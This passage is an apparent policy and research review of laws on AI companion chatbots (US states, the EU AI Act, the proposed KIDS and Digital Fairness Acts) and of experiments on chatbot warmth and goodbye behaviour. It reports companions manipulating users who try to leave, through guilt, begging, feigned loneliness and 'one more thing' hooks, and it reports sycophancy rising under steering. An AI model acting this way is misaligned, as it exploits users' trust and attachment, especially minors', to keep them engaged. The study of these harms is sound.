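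An outsider with a child's account can partly test compliance in both states. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a company took "reasonable measures" under Adam's Law, but the audits and risk assessments could help with that. Under New York's law, a tester would probably find violations within minutes, and the attorney general would have to decide which were worth pursuing.

### Other states and the GUARD Act

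Most other states' companion laws cover chatbots based on what they can do or simulate, impose duties about disclosure and crises, and set stricter rules for minors. Eichen and Leong write that under many of these laws, the protections for minors begin only when the operator knows or has reason to know that the user is a minor. Colorado goes further by requiring age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, so its trigger is closer to New York's.

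Some states, including Washington and Oregon, target techniques for keeping minors engaged. Washington's HB 2225, passed in 2026, restricts manipulative techniques, including feigned loneliness or guilt when a user wants to end a conversation. It also restricts mimicking a romantic partnership, so even a law about engagement contains a role-based clause. Oregon's SB 1546, also from 2026, has a similar rule on feigned distress and restricts rewards at unpredictable intervals. California removed a similar clause on rewards from SB 243 after the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected. The Washington and Oregon laws describe forbidden conduct more concretely than a general ban on manipulation, so companies can more easily test their products against them.

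U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The bill would require chatbot providers to verify users' ages and would ban AI companions for minors. As introduced, it defines a companion as a chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. The word "designed" makes this definition narrower than California's, which uses "capable", so a company could argue that it designed its assistant for work and only failed to prevent friendships. But "facilitate" is broad enough to weaken that argument.

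The bill has not become law. When Hochul signed New York's act in late October 2026, Levy (2026) wrote in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Congress was doing little to regulate AI. President Trump had warned states not to regulate it themselves.

### The test case in California and New York

Under SB 243 as it stands in 2026, the 16-year-old's assistant is a companion chatbot, so its provider must have a crisis protocol. If the provider knows her age, it must also remind her every three hours that the assistant is an AI and take measures against sexual content. The law still allows the assistant to agree to be her boyfriend, recall what she has confided, tell her it missed her and plead with her to stay.

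Adam's Law changes almost all of this from July 2027. The provider must establish that she is 16 or treat her as a child, and must take reasonable measures to prevent the assistant from simulating romantic interest. Saying "I missed you" probably counts as claiming to feel emotion, and pleading with her at bedtime probably counts as discouraging a break. The assistant may recall what she has confided only if the provider has suitable safeguards or a parent has turned memory on.

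If she asks for a best friend instead, the clause on romance no longer applies. The assistant can accept, but it still may not claim to feel emotion, discourage breaks or encourage her to depend on it. California's protection is therefore weaker when the assistant plays a friend than when it plays a boyfriend, but the gap is much smaller than under China's rules.

Starting in January 2027, New York's law forbids both roles because each implies a personal relationship. Clause (f) forbids the assistant from bringing up what she confided last week, and clause (c) forbids the emotional appeal when she says goodnight. The ban applies unless an approved check has identified her as an adult, so the provider doesn't need to know her age for it to apply.

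The 30-year-old woman can keep her AI boyfriend in both states if the provider verifies that she is an adult. Neither state's companion laws then stop it from pleading with her every night. New York's 2025 law probably requires a notice every three hours that it is not human, assuming it asks about her feelings unprompted. California requires a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled, which is unlikely after weeks with an assistant she asked to play the part. If she refuses an age check in New York, she loses both the boyfriend and its pleading. The same would happen in California if the provider chose to treat every user as a child.

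## The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation and exploitation of vulnerability

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit certain vulnerabilities, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Unlike the companion laws of California and New York, it protects adults as well as children from manipulation. It doesn't name any role or type of product, so it applies to general-purpose assistants as much as to companion apps. The article regulates behaviour, but it defines the forbidden behaviour largely by its results.

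The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published two days after the ban took effect, explain how the Commission interprets it, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. The Commission promised to review the guidelines regularly but does not appear to have published a revised version by early December 2026.

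### The elements of each clause

Article 5(1)(a) concerns manipulation, and Article 5(1)(b) concerns the exploitation of vulnerability.

| Element | Clause (a) | Clause (b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Aims to distort behaviour materially, or does so, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision. The person takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken | Aims to distort behaviour materially, or does so |
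| Harm | Causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to |

An authority has to establish every element of a clause and a plausible causal link between them. Because the ban carries the Act's highest fines, the European Commission wants authorities to interpret it narrowly.

Subliminal techniques, such as an image flashed too briefly to notice, matter little for a companion that mainly exchanges text. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. One example in the guidelines is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to carry out a scam. "Purposefully manipulative" techniques, the most relevant to companions, are designed to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, typically by exploiting psychological weaknesses.

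Clause (a) can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The European Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback that rewards them. A provider therefore can't defend itself just by showing that no employee instructed the system to plead with users. But the clause does not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate measures against likely harm.

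The second element, material distortion, comes from consumer law. To make an informed decision, people need to know their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the system may be affecting their behaviour. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the affected group would respond. They can also consider the effect on a particular person if the manipulation is highly personalised, as it may be with companions that adapt to each user.

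Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. They should also ask whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and tried to prevent it. The rule also covers harm that is likely but has not yet happened, so a system likely to produce addiction-like behaviour can break it even if the damage would take a long time to appear.

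### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Clause (a) does not forbid persuasion. In the European Commission's account, persuasion means being open about one's aims, giving accurate information and letting people weigh it freely. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Manipulation usually works covertly and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Consent also matters, so a language-learning app may use subliminal techniques if it explains them and the user freely agrees.

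Suppose a user says goodnight and her AI companion replies, "You have an exam at nine, so we should stop here." That gives her a true and relevant reason to leave and lets her decide. The reply "If you go, I'll be alone all night" implies that the software gets lonely, and it makes leaving feel unkind. This second reply is much closer to manipulation, particularly if the provider earns more when she stays.

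Many cases fall between these. "I enjoyed talking to you" is also literally false, but many users want to hear it and understand it as part of the role they asked for. User awareness is a poor test for companions anyway, because most users know they are talking to software. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, partly address this by extending the ban to influence that people notice but can't resist. An authority would then have to show that a particular user could not resist, and a transcript alone would rarely prove this.

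### The examples closest to companions

The guidelines give one example of a companion app that falls under the ban and one that does not. The first app imitates human speech and emotion and uses emotional cues to influence its users. They become dependent on it and show addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to significant harm such as suicidal behaviour. The second has a human-like design that makes it more appealing and keeps users more engaged. It is not banned because it does nothing else manipulative that is likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

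The two apps could have the same persona and memory. They differ mainly in what happens to their users, and the provider may not know that until long after launch.

The European Commission also gives the example of a game that analyses each child's behaviour and uses personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. Such a game can break clause (b) because it could cause lost sleep, poor concentration and social difficulties. A companion would work in much the same way if it occasionally sent a child an especially affectionate message or a new picture, timed to bring the child back. Oregon's law restricts such rewards for minors directly, whereas an EU authority must also show that they are likely to cause serious harm.

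The guidelines also describe a therapeutic chatbot for people with mental disabilities, which can break clause (b) if it exploits their limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products or steer them towards harmful behaviour. Another therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and the Commission considers it lawful because the health benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort. Under Illinois law, the first question would be whether either chatbot was offering therapy without a licensed professional. Under Article 5, the chatbot's role matters only if it helps to show that the chatbot exploited a patient's trust.

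In one example particularly close to the test case, an AI system imitates human emotional responses with children, which fosters unhealthy attachment, manipulates how long they use it and distorts their understanding of human relationships. The European Commission thinks this can exploit children's vulnerability and cause anxiety, dependence and longer-term harm. It also recommends a precautionary approach for children when the evidence is uncertain and the potential harm is significant.

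### The girl and the woman

In the test case, an authority applying Article 5 would focus on the assistant's pleading with the 16-year-old at bedtime, perhaps together with its messages about missing her and its use of what she has confided. The assistant does not break Article 5 by agreeing to be her boyfriend.

Under clause (a), the authority must first show that pleading is a manipulative technique and not an occasional lapse. A pattern across many conversations would help, as would evidence that the provider knew about it and left it in place. The authority must then show that the pleading impairs the girl's ability to make an informed decision and leads her to stay when she would otherwise have left. She might have stayed anyway because she was enjoying the conversation or couldn't sleep.

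The provider's own tests might settle that question. Suppose it compared two versions of the assistant and found that teenagers stayed 12 minutes longer after saying goodnight if the assistant pleaded with them to stay. This would be good evidence that pleading changes behaviour. But losing 12 minutes of sleep is not significant harm, and a week-long test can't show whether a year of such nights makes depression more likely. The authority would need separate evidence of a link to depression, and the provider could reply that the teenagers who stayed longest were already unhappy.

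Events in the girl's life outside the conversation make causation even harder to establish. If her parents are separating and she becomes depressed, the pleading may have contributed little. The European Commission accepts that a provider may be unable to foresee harm from events in a user's life that it doesn't know about. That defence is weaker for a companion than for most products because the girl may have told the assistant about the separation. If the assistant used her distress to keep her talking, the provider can hardly call that distress an outside factor.

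Clause (b) seems better suited to her case. It protects everyone under 18 and doesn't require the authority to show that the assistant impaired her ability to make an informed decision. The authority must still show that the assistant exploited a vulnerability due to her age, materially changed her behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm.

It is less clear which clause applies if the assistant pleads with all its users in the same way. Where both clauses seem to apply, the guidelines give priority to (a) if the exploitation works regardless of a person's specific vulnerability. The provider could argue that its assistant treats teenagers like everyone else, so the authority must meet the harder test in (a). That would be odd, since the same plea may affect a lonely 16-year-old far more than an adult. An authority could reply that a provider is exploiting children's age if it knows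 they use its assistant and leaves the pleading in place.

The woman of 30 will usually have to rely on clause (a). Loneliness and grief do not count as vulnerabilities under clause (b) because anyone may experience them. Exploiting them can still be manipulation under clause (a). If she has a long-term mental impairment, clause (b) may protect her as a person with a disability. Otherwise the provider can point out that she is an adult who knew the assistant was software, asked for a boyfriend and could have closed the app.

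Asking for a best friend instead of a boyfriend changes nothing in either case. Article 5 therefore avoids the relabelling problem that weakens China's ban on virtual partners. But unlike that ban, it requires proof of actual or likely harm.

### Whether authorities can use an open-ended ban

A legal analysis by SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a French university law clinic, and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, finds that Article 5 offers little protection against AI companions because the forbidden practices are hard to define with certainty and the requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm. The analysis recommends amending the Act to recognise the psychological damage of dependency without requiring physical harm.

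The first reason is persuasive, but the second seems overstated, because the guidelines include psychological harm and use a companion app as the example. The main difficulty is that psychological harm, according to the Commission, can build up slowly, may not be obvious at first and is harder to measure than other kinds. The amendment would still be useful, because the guidelines don't bind a court and a company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover would contest every element.

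SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC also want EU-wide liability rules that make it easier for victims to prove their case and claim compensation for psychological damage. Anyone can already complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of Article 5, but victims who want compensation have to rely on other EU or national liability law. They would have much the same difficulty proving causation as the authority.

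In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a discussion paper for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, Goutbeek (2026) argues that enforcing the existing rules will be "near-impossible" unless regulators can systematically monitor addictive and manipulative design. Many harms from AI companions occur in private conversations, involve uses the provider did not intend and affect some people much more than others. He adds that studying these harms in clinical settings would make the chatbots medical devices under the law, which discourages the research regulators need.

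The strongest practical objection to relying on Article 5 is that a national authority would struggle to prove harm. It can create accounts and check whether a companion pleads with users to stay, but it can't recreate a teenager's year with one. The provider has the best evidence: the conversations, the usage data and perhaps the results of its own tests. To establish harm, an authority would need that evidence as well as information about users' health, which the provider may not have.

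Goutbeek proposes independent assessments of AI companions, modelled on Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and publishes safety ratings. Assessors could run the same conversations on every major companion and compare how each responds to a user who wants to leave. The results would show which providers had found a way to keep their companions from pleading with users to stay, though they would not prove that any particular user had been harmed. A provider whose companion still pleaded after its competitors' had stopped would find it harder to claim that the behaviour was unavoidable.

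Unlike a list such as New York's, an open-ended clause can cover designs that nobody has thought of yet. Few legislators would think to ban a companion whose memories of the user fade unless she talks to it every day, but this design could break Article 5 if it caused serious compulsive use. Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, points out in Tech Policy Press that the ban on manipulative techniques applies to all AI systems, including those otherwise subject only to basic transparency duties.

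That breadth helps in the most serious cases, such as a companion that repeatedly encourages suicide, where the harm is linked fairly directly to the conversation. It helps much less with dependence that develops slowly, where a specific ban is easier to apply.

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes the forbidden output and doesn't require an authority to prove distorted behaviour or significant harm. Legislators could write a similar ban on AI companions pleading with users who try to leave, much as Washington's law restricts this for minors.

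### Disclosure and other EU law

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), authorities began enforcing the new transparency rules on 2 August 2026. The duty protects people who might mistake a companion for a human, but it does little for the girl, who knew the assistant was an AI when she asked it to be her boyfriend. The European Commission notes that a chatbot may manipulate someone even after telling them it is an AI, so complying with Article 50 is not a complete defence under Article 5.

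Negreiro and Anaç (2026) note in a briefing for the European Parliament's research service that the EU has no legal framework specifically for AI companions, but several general laws may apply.

Consumer law bans unfair commercial practices that are likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. Authorities don't have to show significant harm. The ban applies more clearly to a companion that begs a user to renew her subscription than to one that begs her to stay for another hour of free conversation. General product safety law doesn't require significant harm either, and it requires consumer products to be safe for mental as well as physical health.

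Data protection law limits what a provider may do with the intimate information users disclose. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC doubt that consent is a sound legal basis for using such data when the user is vulnerable. Italy's data protection authority has fined Replika's provider under this law. However, a provider could handle data lawfully and still make its companion plead with users.

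The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, forbids manipulative interfaces and requires platforms to protect minors. But standalone chatbots are in a "regulatory grey" area, according to MLex's *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes*. The act probably suits sites where users publish characters for others better than it suits private conversations with an assistant.

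### Parliament's minimum age and the KIDS Act

The European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors* describes a proposal by its members to set a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, social media and video-sharing platforms, with access for younger users if their parents agree. The European Parliament (2025) later adopted a resolution on protecting minors online, but such resolutions are not legally binding. A minimum age of 16 would not affect the girl in the test case, because she is old enough.

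The European Commission took a different approach in its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* of 17 September 2026. The proposal would limit independent account creation by children under 15 on social networks and video-sharing platforms, but would subject companions to design rules. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains these rules in detail. Article 14 would require providers to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The same duty would apply to general-purpose chatbots that minors can use.

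The proposal would also stop these systems from using information from a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it. New York's memory limit has no such exception. Providers would have to assess the risks before launch and, except for the smallest companies, monitor them afterwards. Fines could reach 6% of turnover, according to *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026).

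Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, presented the plan in terms of the role chatbots play. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports her saying that they would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors. The proposed text is narrower. Roeingh points out that it bans only designs that are likely to make children dependent, not companionship or emotional engagement.

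For the girl, this would remove the hardest parts of an Article 5 case. An authority would not have to link the pleading to a changed decision and then to serious harm, because showing that emotional dependence was likely would be enough. It would still have to decide when attachment becomes dependence, and Roeingh notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. He also considers it a gap that the proposal does not address training, which does much to shape how a chatbot behaves.

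### The Digital Fairness Act

The KIDS Act would not help the woman of 30, but the Digital Fairness Act might. The Commission proposed it on 11 November 2026, and it would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the proposal's general ban on online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The ban would apply to every business with an online interface and would not require significant harm.

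It would cover a companion's pleading only if the words of a conversation count as part of the interface. A hard-to-find "leave" button would clearly count. A message generated for one user is a less certain case, although the provider shapes such messages when it trains and instructs the model. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question its scope and coherence.

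The proposal also defines vulnerability more broadly than clause (b). Its definition includes a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement, which could protect someone who turns to an AI companion after a death. The proposal would let the Commission add deceptive designs to a list of forbidden practices without a full new law. If pleading qualified as such a design, the EU could keep a general ban for new practices and add pleading to the list once it had enough evidence.

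Goutbeek had asked for the act to go further on AI. In April he called for limits on advertising in AI products that people use for emotional support, and for a duty of care in emotionally sensitive settings. He worries that providers funded by advertising earn more when conversations are longer and more intimate, which gives them a reason to encourage the dependence that regulators want to prevent. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that critics consider the Commission's proposal too weak, even though it would let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling.

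When the Commission published the proposal, neither the Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had taken a position on it. Its rules would apply 12 months after it entered into force, and the Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for the most widespread violations.

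## What controlled experiments show about role and behaviour

China's ban on virtual partners for minors rests on the idea that the role itself is harmful. Washington's rule against companions pretending to be lonely targets behaviour, and California's daily limits for children target the amount of use. Experiments can in principle separate the effects of these three factors, because researchers randomly assign participants to different kinds of companion. So far, researchers have learned a fair amount about behaviour, less about the amount of use and almost nothing about role.

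### Voice, topic and time spent

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI report a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an interaction mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice). This produced nine groups of about 109 people.

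Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a statistically significant effect on any of these outcomes. The first version of the paper reported such effects, so summaries based on that version are out of date.

The chatbot still behaved differently between the groups. Using automated classifiers, Fang and colleagues found empathetic replies in 47% of text messages and 29% of messages in the neutral voice. The chatbot ignored users' boundaries in about 14% of messages in the engaging voice and 3% of text messages. But these differences were side effects of the format, and nobody designed them to make users attached, so the trial is weak evidence that a companion's behaviour doesn't matter.

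People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This is the main evidence that harm depends on the amount of use, but the researchers did not assign how much each person used it. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. To find out whether a two-hour limit like California's helps, researchers would have to assign the limit to some people and not to others.

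Fang and colleagues also found more dependence among people who trusted the chatbot more or were more drawn to it socially. Participants rated the chatbot at the end of the study, so some may have come to see it as a friend because they already depended on it. The finding therefore doesn't establish that seeing a chatbot as a friend is risky.

Everyone in this trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial that made this comparison. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships.

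### How steering changes one trait

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested behaviour more directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The team, which included researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, varied how strongly a single language model, Llama-3.1-70B, sought a relationship with the user. They define relationship-seeking as humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal interest in the user.

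A language model passes text through a series of layers. Each layer represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to predict what comes next. Steering changes these numbers while the model runs.

The researchers first had AI models write thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one distant. If a user mentions a bad day at work, for example, the first reply might express worry about her and the second might list ways to manage a workload. The researchers then searched for one list of numbers, the steering vector *v*, that would make the warm reply more likely when they added it at layer 31 and less likely when they subtracted it. For each pair, the training procedure tried to increase this quantity:

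*d* × [log(*p*ᵥ(warm) / *p*₀(warm)) − log(*p*ᵥ(distant) / *p*₀(distant))]

*p*₀ is the probability that the unaltered model gives a reply, and *p*ᵥ is the probability of the same reply after the vector *v* is added or subtracted. The direction *d* is +1 when the procedure adds the vector and −1 when it subtracts it. Training adjusted only *v*, not the model's own parameters.

During each conversation, the experiment added λ*v* to the model's activations *h* at layer 31, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. The model was most distant at −1, behaved as usual at 0 and was warmest at +1.

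The underlying model is the same at every dose, so differences between the groups are unlikely to come from one group having a more capable chatbot. Scores on most standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's, but sycophancy rose from 37% to 89% between λ = −1.5 and λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Steering therefore changed several related habits at once, and the trial can't show which of them mattered.

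How a provider sets a model's manner also affects how much that manner changes when a user asks for a new role. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked the model, partway through a conversation, to talk like a close friend or to act more like a tool. Models that had only written instructions about their manner shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In the test case, a model with a written instruction to stay businesslike might stop following it when the girl asks for a boyfriend. A provider that changed the model's internal workings could probably keep it businesslike more reliably. A provider can thus adjust conduct without withdrawing the product or rewriting its persona.

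### A month with a warmer or cooler model

The main trial recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender and race. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned about 400 people to each dose. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional topics and half debated UK policy. Separately, half had a version that remembered earlier conversations. The trial retained 91% of those who started.

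The table compares the two warm doses with the two cool ones. The differences are points on a scale from 0 to 100, except in the last two rows.

| Outcome | Warm minus cool |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
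| Seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

In the trial, warm behaviour from the AI made people more attached to it without making them better or worse off on average. The estimate for emotional health rules out an average effect larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation in either direction. But an average over ordinary adults could hide serious harm to a few people, and the trial included no children.

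The pattern over time is more worrying than the averages. In the first session, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cool ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same period, people grew sadder about the week's conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the warm models. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the distinction in addiction research between liking something and wanting it.

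About 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. The researchers estimated that one extra person fell into this group for every 23 who had a warm model instead of a cool one, a difference of about four percentage points. When warmth was combined with emotional topics, the estimate was one extra person for every 11. This is only an early sign of dependence, because the classification counts any rise or fall in a person's ratings, however slight, and doesn't use a clinical assessment.

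One measure tracked what participants did instead of what they reported. At the end, they could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model. About 44% said goodbye, with no significant overall difference between the warm and cool groups. Goodbyes were also common at the coldest setting, where 16% of those who said goodbye felt worse afterwards.

All participants had the same short daily sessions, so longer use can't explain the greater attachment to the warm models. A child could talk to a warm companion for ten minutes a day without reaching California's two-hour limit or China's two-hour reminder.

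Memory, which New York forbids and California restricts for minors, had little effect on most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it. Participants found warm models more personalised even when the models had no memory. These results weaken the case for treating memory as the main danger, though four weeks of short chats may be too little to show the effect memory would have after a year of confiding in a companion.

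Attachment also depended on the degree of warmth. It peaked at λ = 0.5, and the warmest setting put people off. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the median 2025 model scored about 0.28. A law that banned only the most extreme displays of affection would therefore still allow the moderate warmth that produced the most attachment.

The model had no friend persona, but its manner led people to see it as more of a friend. Behaviour can therefore create a role, so a provider that removes every "best friend" persona from its catalogue may still offer a model that users see as a friend.

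There is less evidence on younger users. *I am here for you* (2025) showed adolescents and their parents matched transcripts of a chatbot helping with an everyday peer problem. One version used phrases such as "I am here for you", and the other had a more transparent style. Most adolescents preferred the first and felt emotionally closer to it, although they found the two equally helpful. Participants were judging someone else's conversation, so the study measured how appealing the chatbot was but not whether users would come to depend on it.

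### What happens after goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied goodbyes to chatbots, like the girl's goodnight in the test case. They first checked how often people say goodbye, and found farewells in between 11% and 23% of conversations in records from two chatbot services and an earlier experiment. The share was higher in longer conversations and passed half in some of the longest. A rule that applies when a user says goodbye would therefore miss most conversations but cover many of the most absorbed users.

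The researchers then had an AI model play the user in 1,200 conversations, 200 with each of six companion apps. After four exchanges the simulated user said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. They counted it as manipulative if, for instance, it made the user feel guilty, ignored the goodbye or hinted at something she would miss by leaving. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, gave none. The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish, and the average across all six apps is 31%.

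Flourish is a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time. Its better record could come from its role, its business model or its training, and the audit can't separate these.

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye, to measure how its reply affected them. Each person received one of six replies at random and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read similar replies from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

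| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 48 |
| The companion needs the user and begs her to stay | 42 seconds | 70 |
| The user owes the companion an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| The companion grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| The companion has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |

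All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The strongest, which promised one more thing, had a large effect of about one standard deviation. Curiosity explained much of that reply's effect, while anger led people to write more in response to all five. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, and found that three-quarters of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave and that many were being polite to the software.

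Begging, the tactic legislators tend to have in mind, was among the least effective and annoyed people. The promise of one more thing worked best and made people no more likely to quit than the neutral farewell did. A regulator that waits for complaints would probably hear about the begging and miss the promise. Washington's law names feigned loneliness and guilt, which the promise doesn't involve, though the law's wider restriction on manipulative techniques might cover it. China's Article 19 is simpler because it requires the service to stop when a user asks to leave.

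Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the promise worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it evidently doesn't need a deep relationship. Pleas that rely on guilt might need one, so an experiment in which people had known the companion for only fifteen minutes could easily underestimate their effect on the girl in the test case.

These experiments show that how a companion responds to a goodbye changes what people do next, which would help an authority prove one element of an Article 5 case. They don't establish harm, because the most effective reply kept people 82 seconds longer on a single occasion, and nobody measured their sleep, loneliness or dependence afterwards.

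### The missing role experiment

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to an AI friend, partner, assistant or counsellor while keeping the AI's conduct the same. The trial by Kirk and colleagues varied the conduct of its AI, Jessie, but she was a companion to every participant. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* describes an experiment that varied an AI counsellor's appearance and how much it disclosed about itself, but not its role.

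The closest thing to an experiment on role is a study of expectations. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) asked 148 students to imagine messaging a coach or counsellor bot and a friend or companion bot. They wanted warmth, humour and personality from the friend, and valued active listening in both. People evidently expect different things from different roles, but none of the students used either bot over an extended period.

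*CompanionSim* (2026) isolates the effect of something close to a role claim. American participants rated AI-generated examples of companion behaviour, and they gave lower likeability and trust scores to those in which the system claimed a relationship with the user. Announcing the role could put people off if this effect lasted, but first impressions are a poor guide to attachment, as the fading appeal of the warm models shows.

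Observational evidence suggests that people become dependent on AI companions in non-romantic roles as well as romantic ones. In the conversations that *From Reliance to Overreliance* analyses, one participant relied on a romantic persona called Alaric, while another kept returning to a persona called Psychologist for advice about a girl he liked. The participants chose these personas themselves, so the two cases can't show which role carries more risk.

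A trial could separate the effects of role and behaviour by varying them independently. For example, it could use four roles (partner, friend, tutor and counsellor) and two responses to users who say goodbye, either pleading with them to stay or letting them go. Every participant would use the same model with the same memory and level of warmth. The companion's name, description and opening message would state its role. Before the trial, independent readers would compare transcripts with these labels removed to check that the partner was no more affectionate than the tutor.

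Comparing an AI tutor with an AI "boyfriend" that behaves exactly the same way would measure only the effect of the label, since affection is part of being a partner. A second comparison would therefore let each role behave as it normally does, so the boyfriend could flirt. If the boyfriend caused more dependence only in the second comparison, the cause would be the flirting, and a law could forbid flirting in any persona.

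The trial would need roughly 800 people in each of the eight groups, or more than 6,000 in all, to detect whether pleading does more harm when it comes from a partner than from a tutor, if the extra harm is a fifth of a standard deviation. It should last for months and measure outcomes outside the chat, such as sleep, time with friends and how people cope with a week without the companion.

The experiment would also need to account for participants' earlier experience with AI companions. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people for four weeks and found that their view of their own AI companion strongly predicted their view of the generic chatbot used in the study. Someone who has an AI boyfriend may treat an assigned tutor as a boyfriend too. The researchers should therefore spread existing companion users evenly across the groups and ask all participants which role they think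 the assigned companion plays.

Ethics boards are unlikely to approve a trial that assigns AI romantic partners to 14-year-olds, so the evidence on minors, whom most of these laws protect, will remain indirect. Researchers could test every role, including romantic partner, with young adults and limit minors to safer comparisons, such as a warm tutor and a plain one.

### Measuring conduct

A behaviour-based rule also needs a test that an inspector can repeat. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) offers a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a scoring method. Its 31 themes come from Reddit posts about ChatGPT and include giving the chatbot a name, grieving and calling it a romantic partner. AI models wrote prompts for each theme, 368 in all. In one, a user tells the chatbot that it is the only one who truly understands her.

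The scoring covers four behaviours that encourage companionship: flattery or excessive agreement, human-like claims, attempts to prolong the conversation, and presenting the AI as better than people. It also covers four that set limits: directing the user to other people, admitting that the model can't replace a professional, pointing out that it is a program, and declining a human role. Because the last of these shows whether a model accepts an invitation to be someone's partner, the benchmark partly tests roles as well as conduct.

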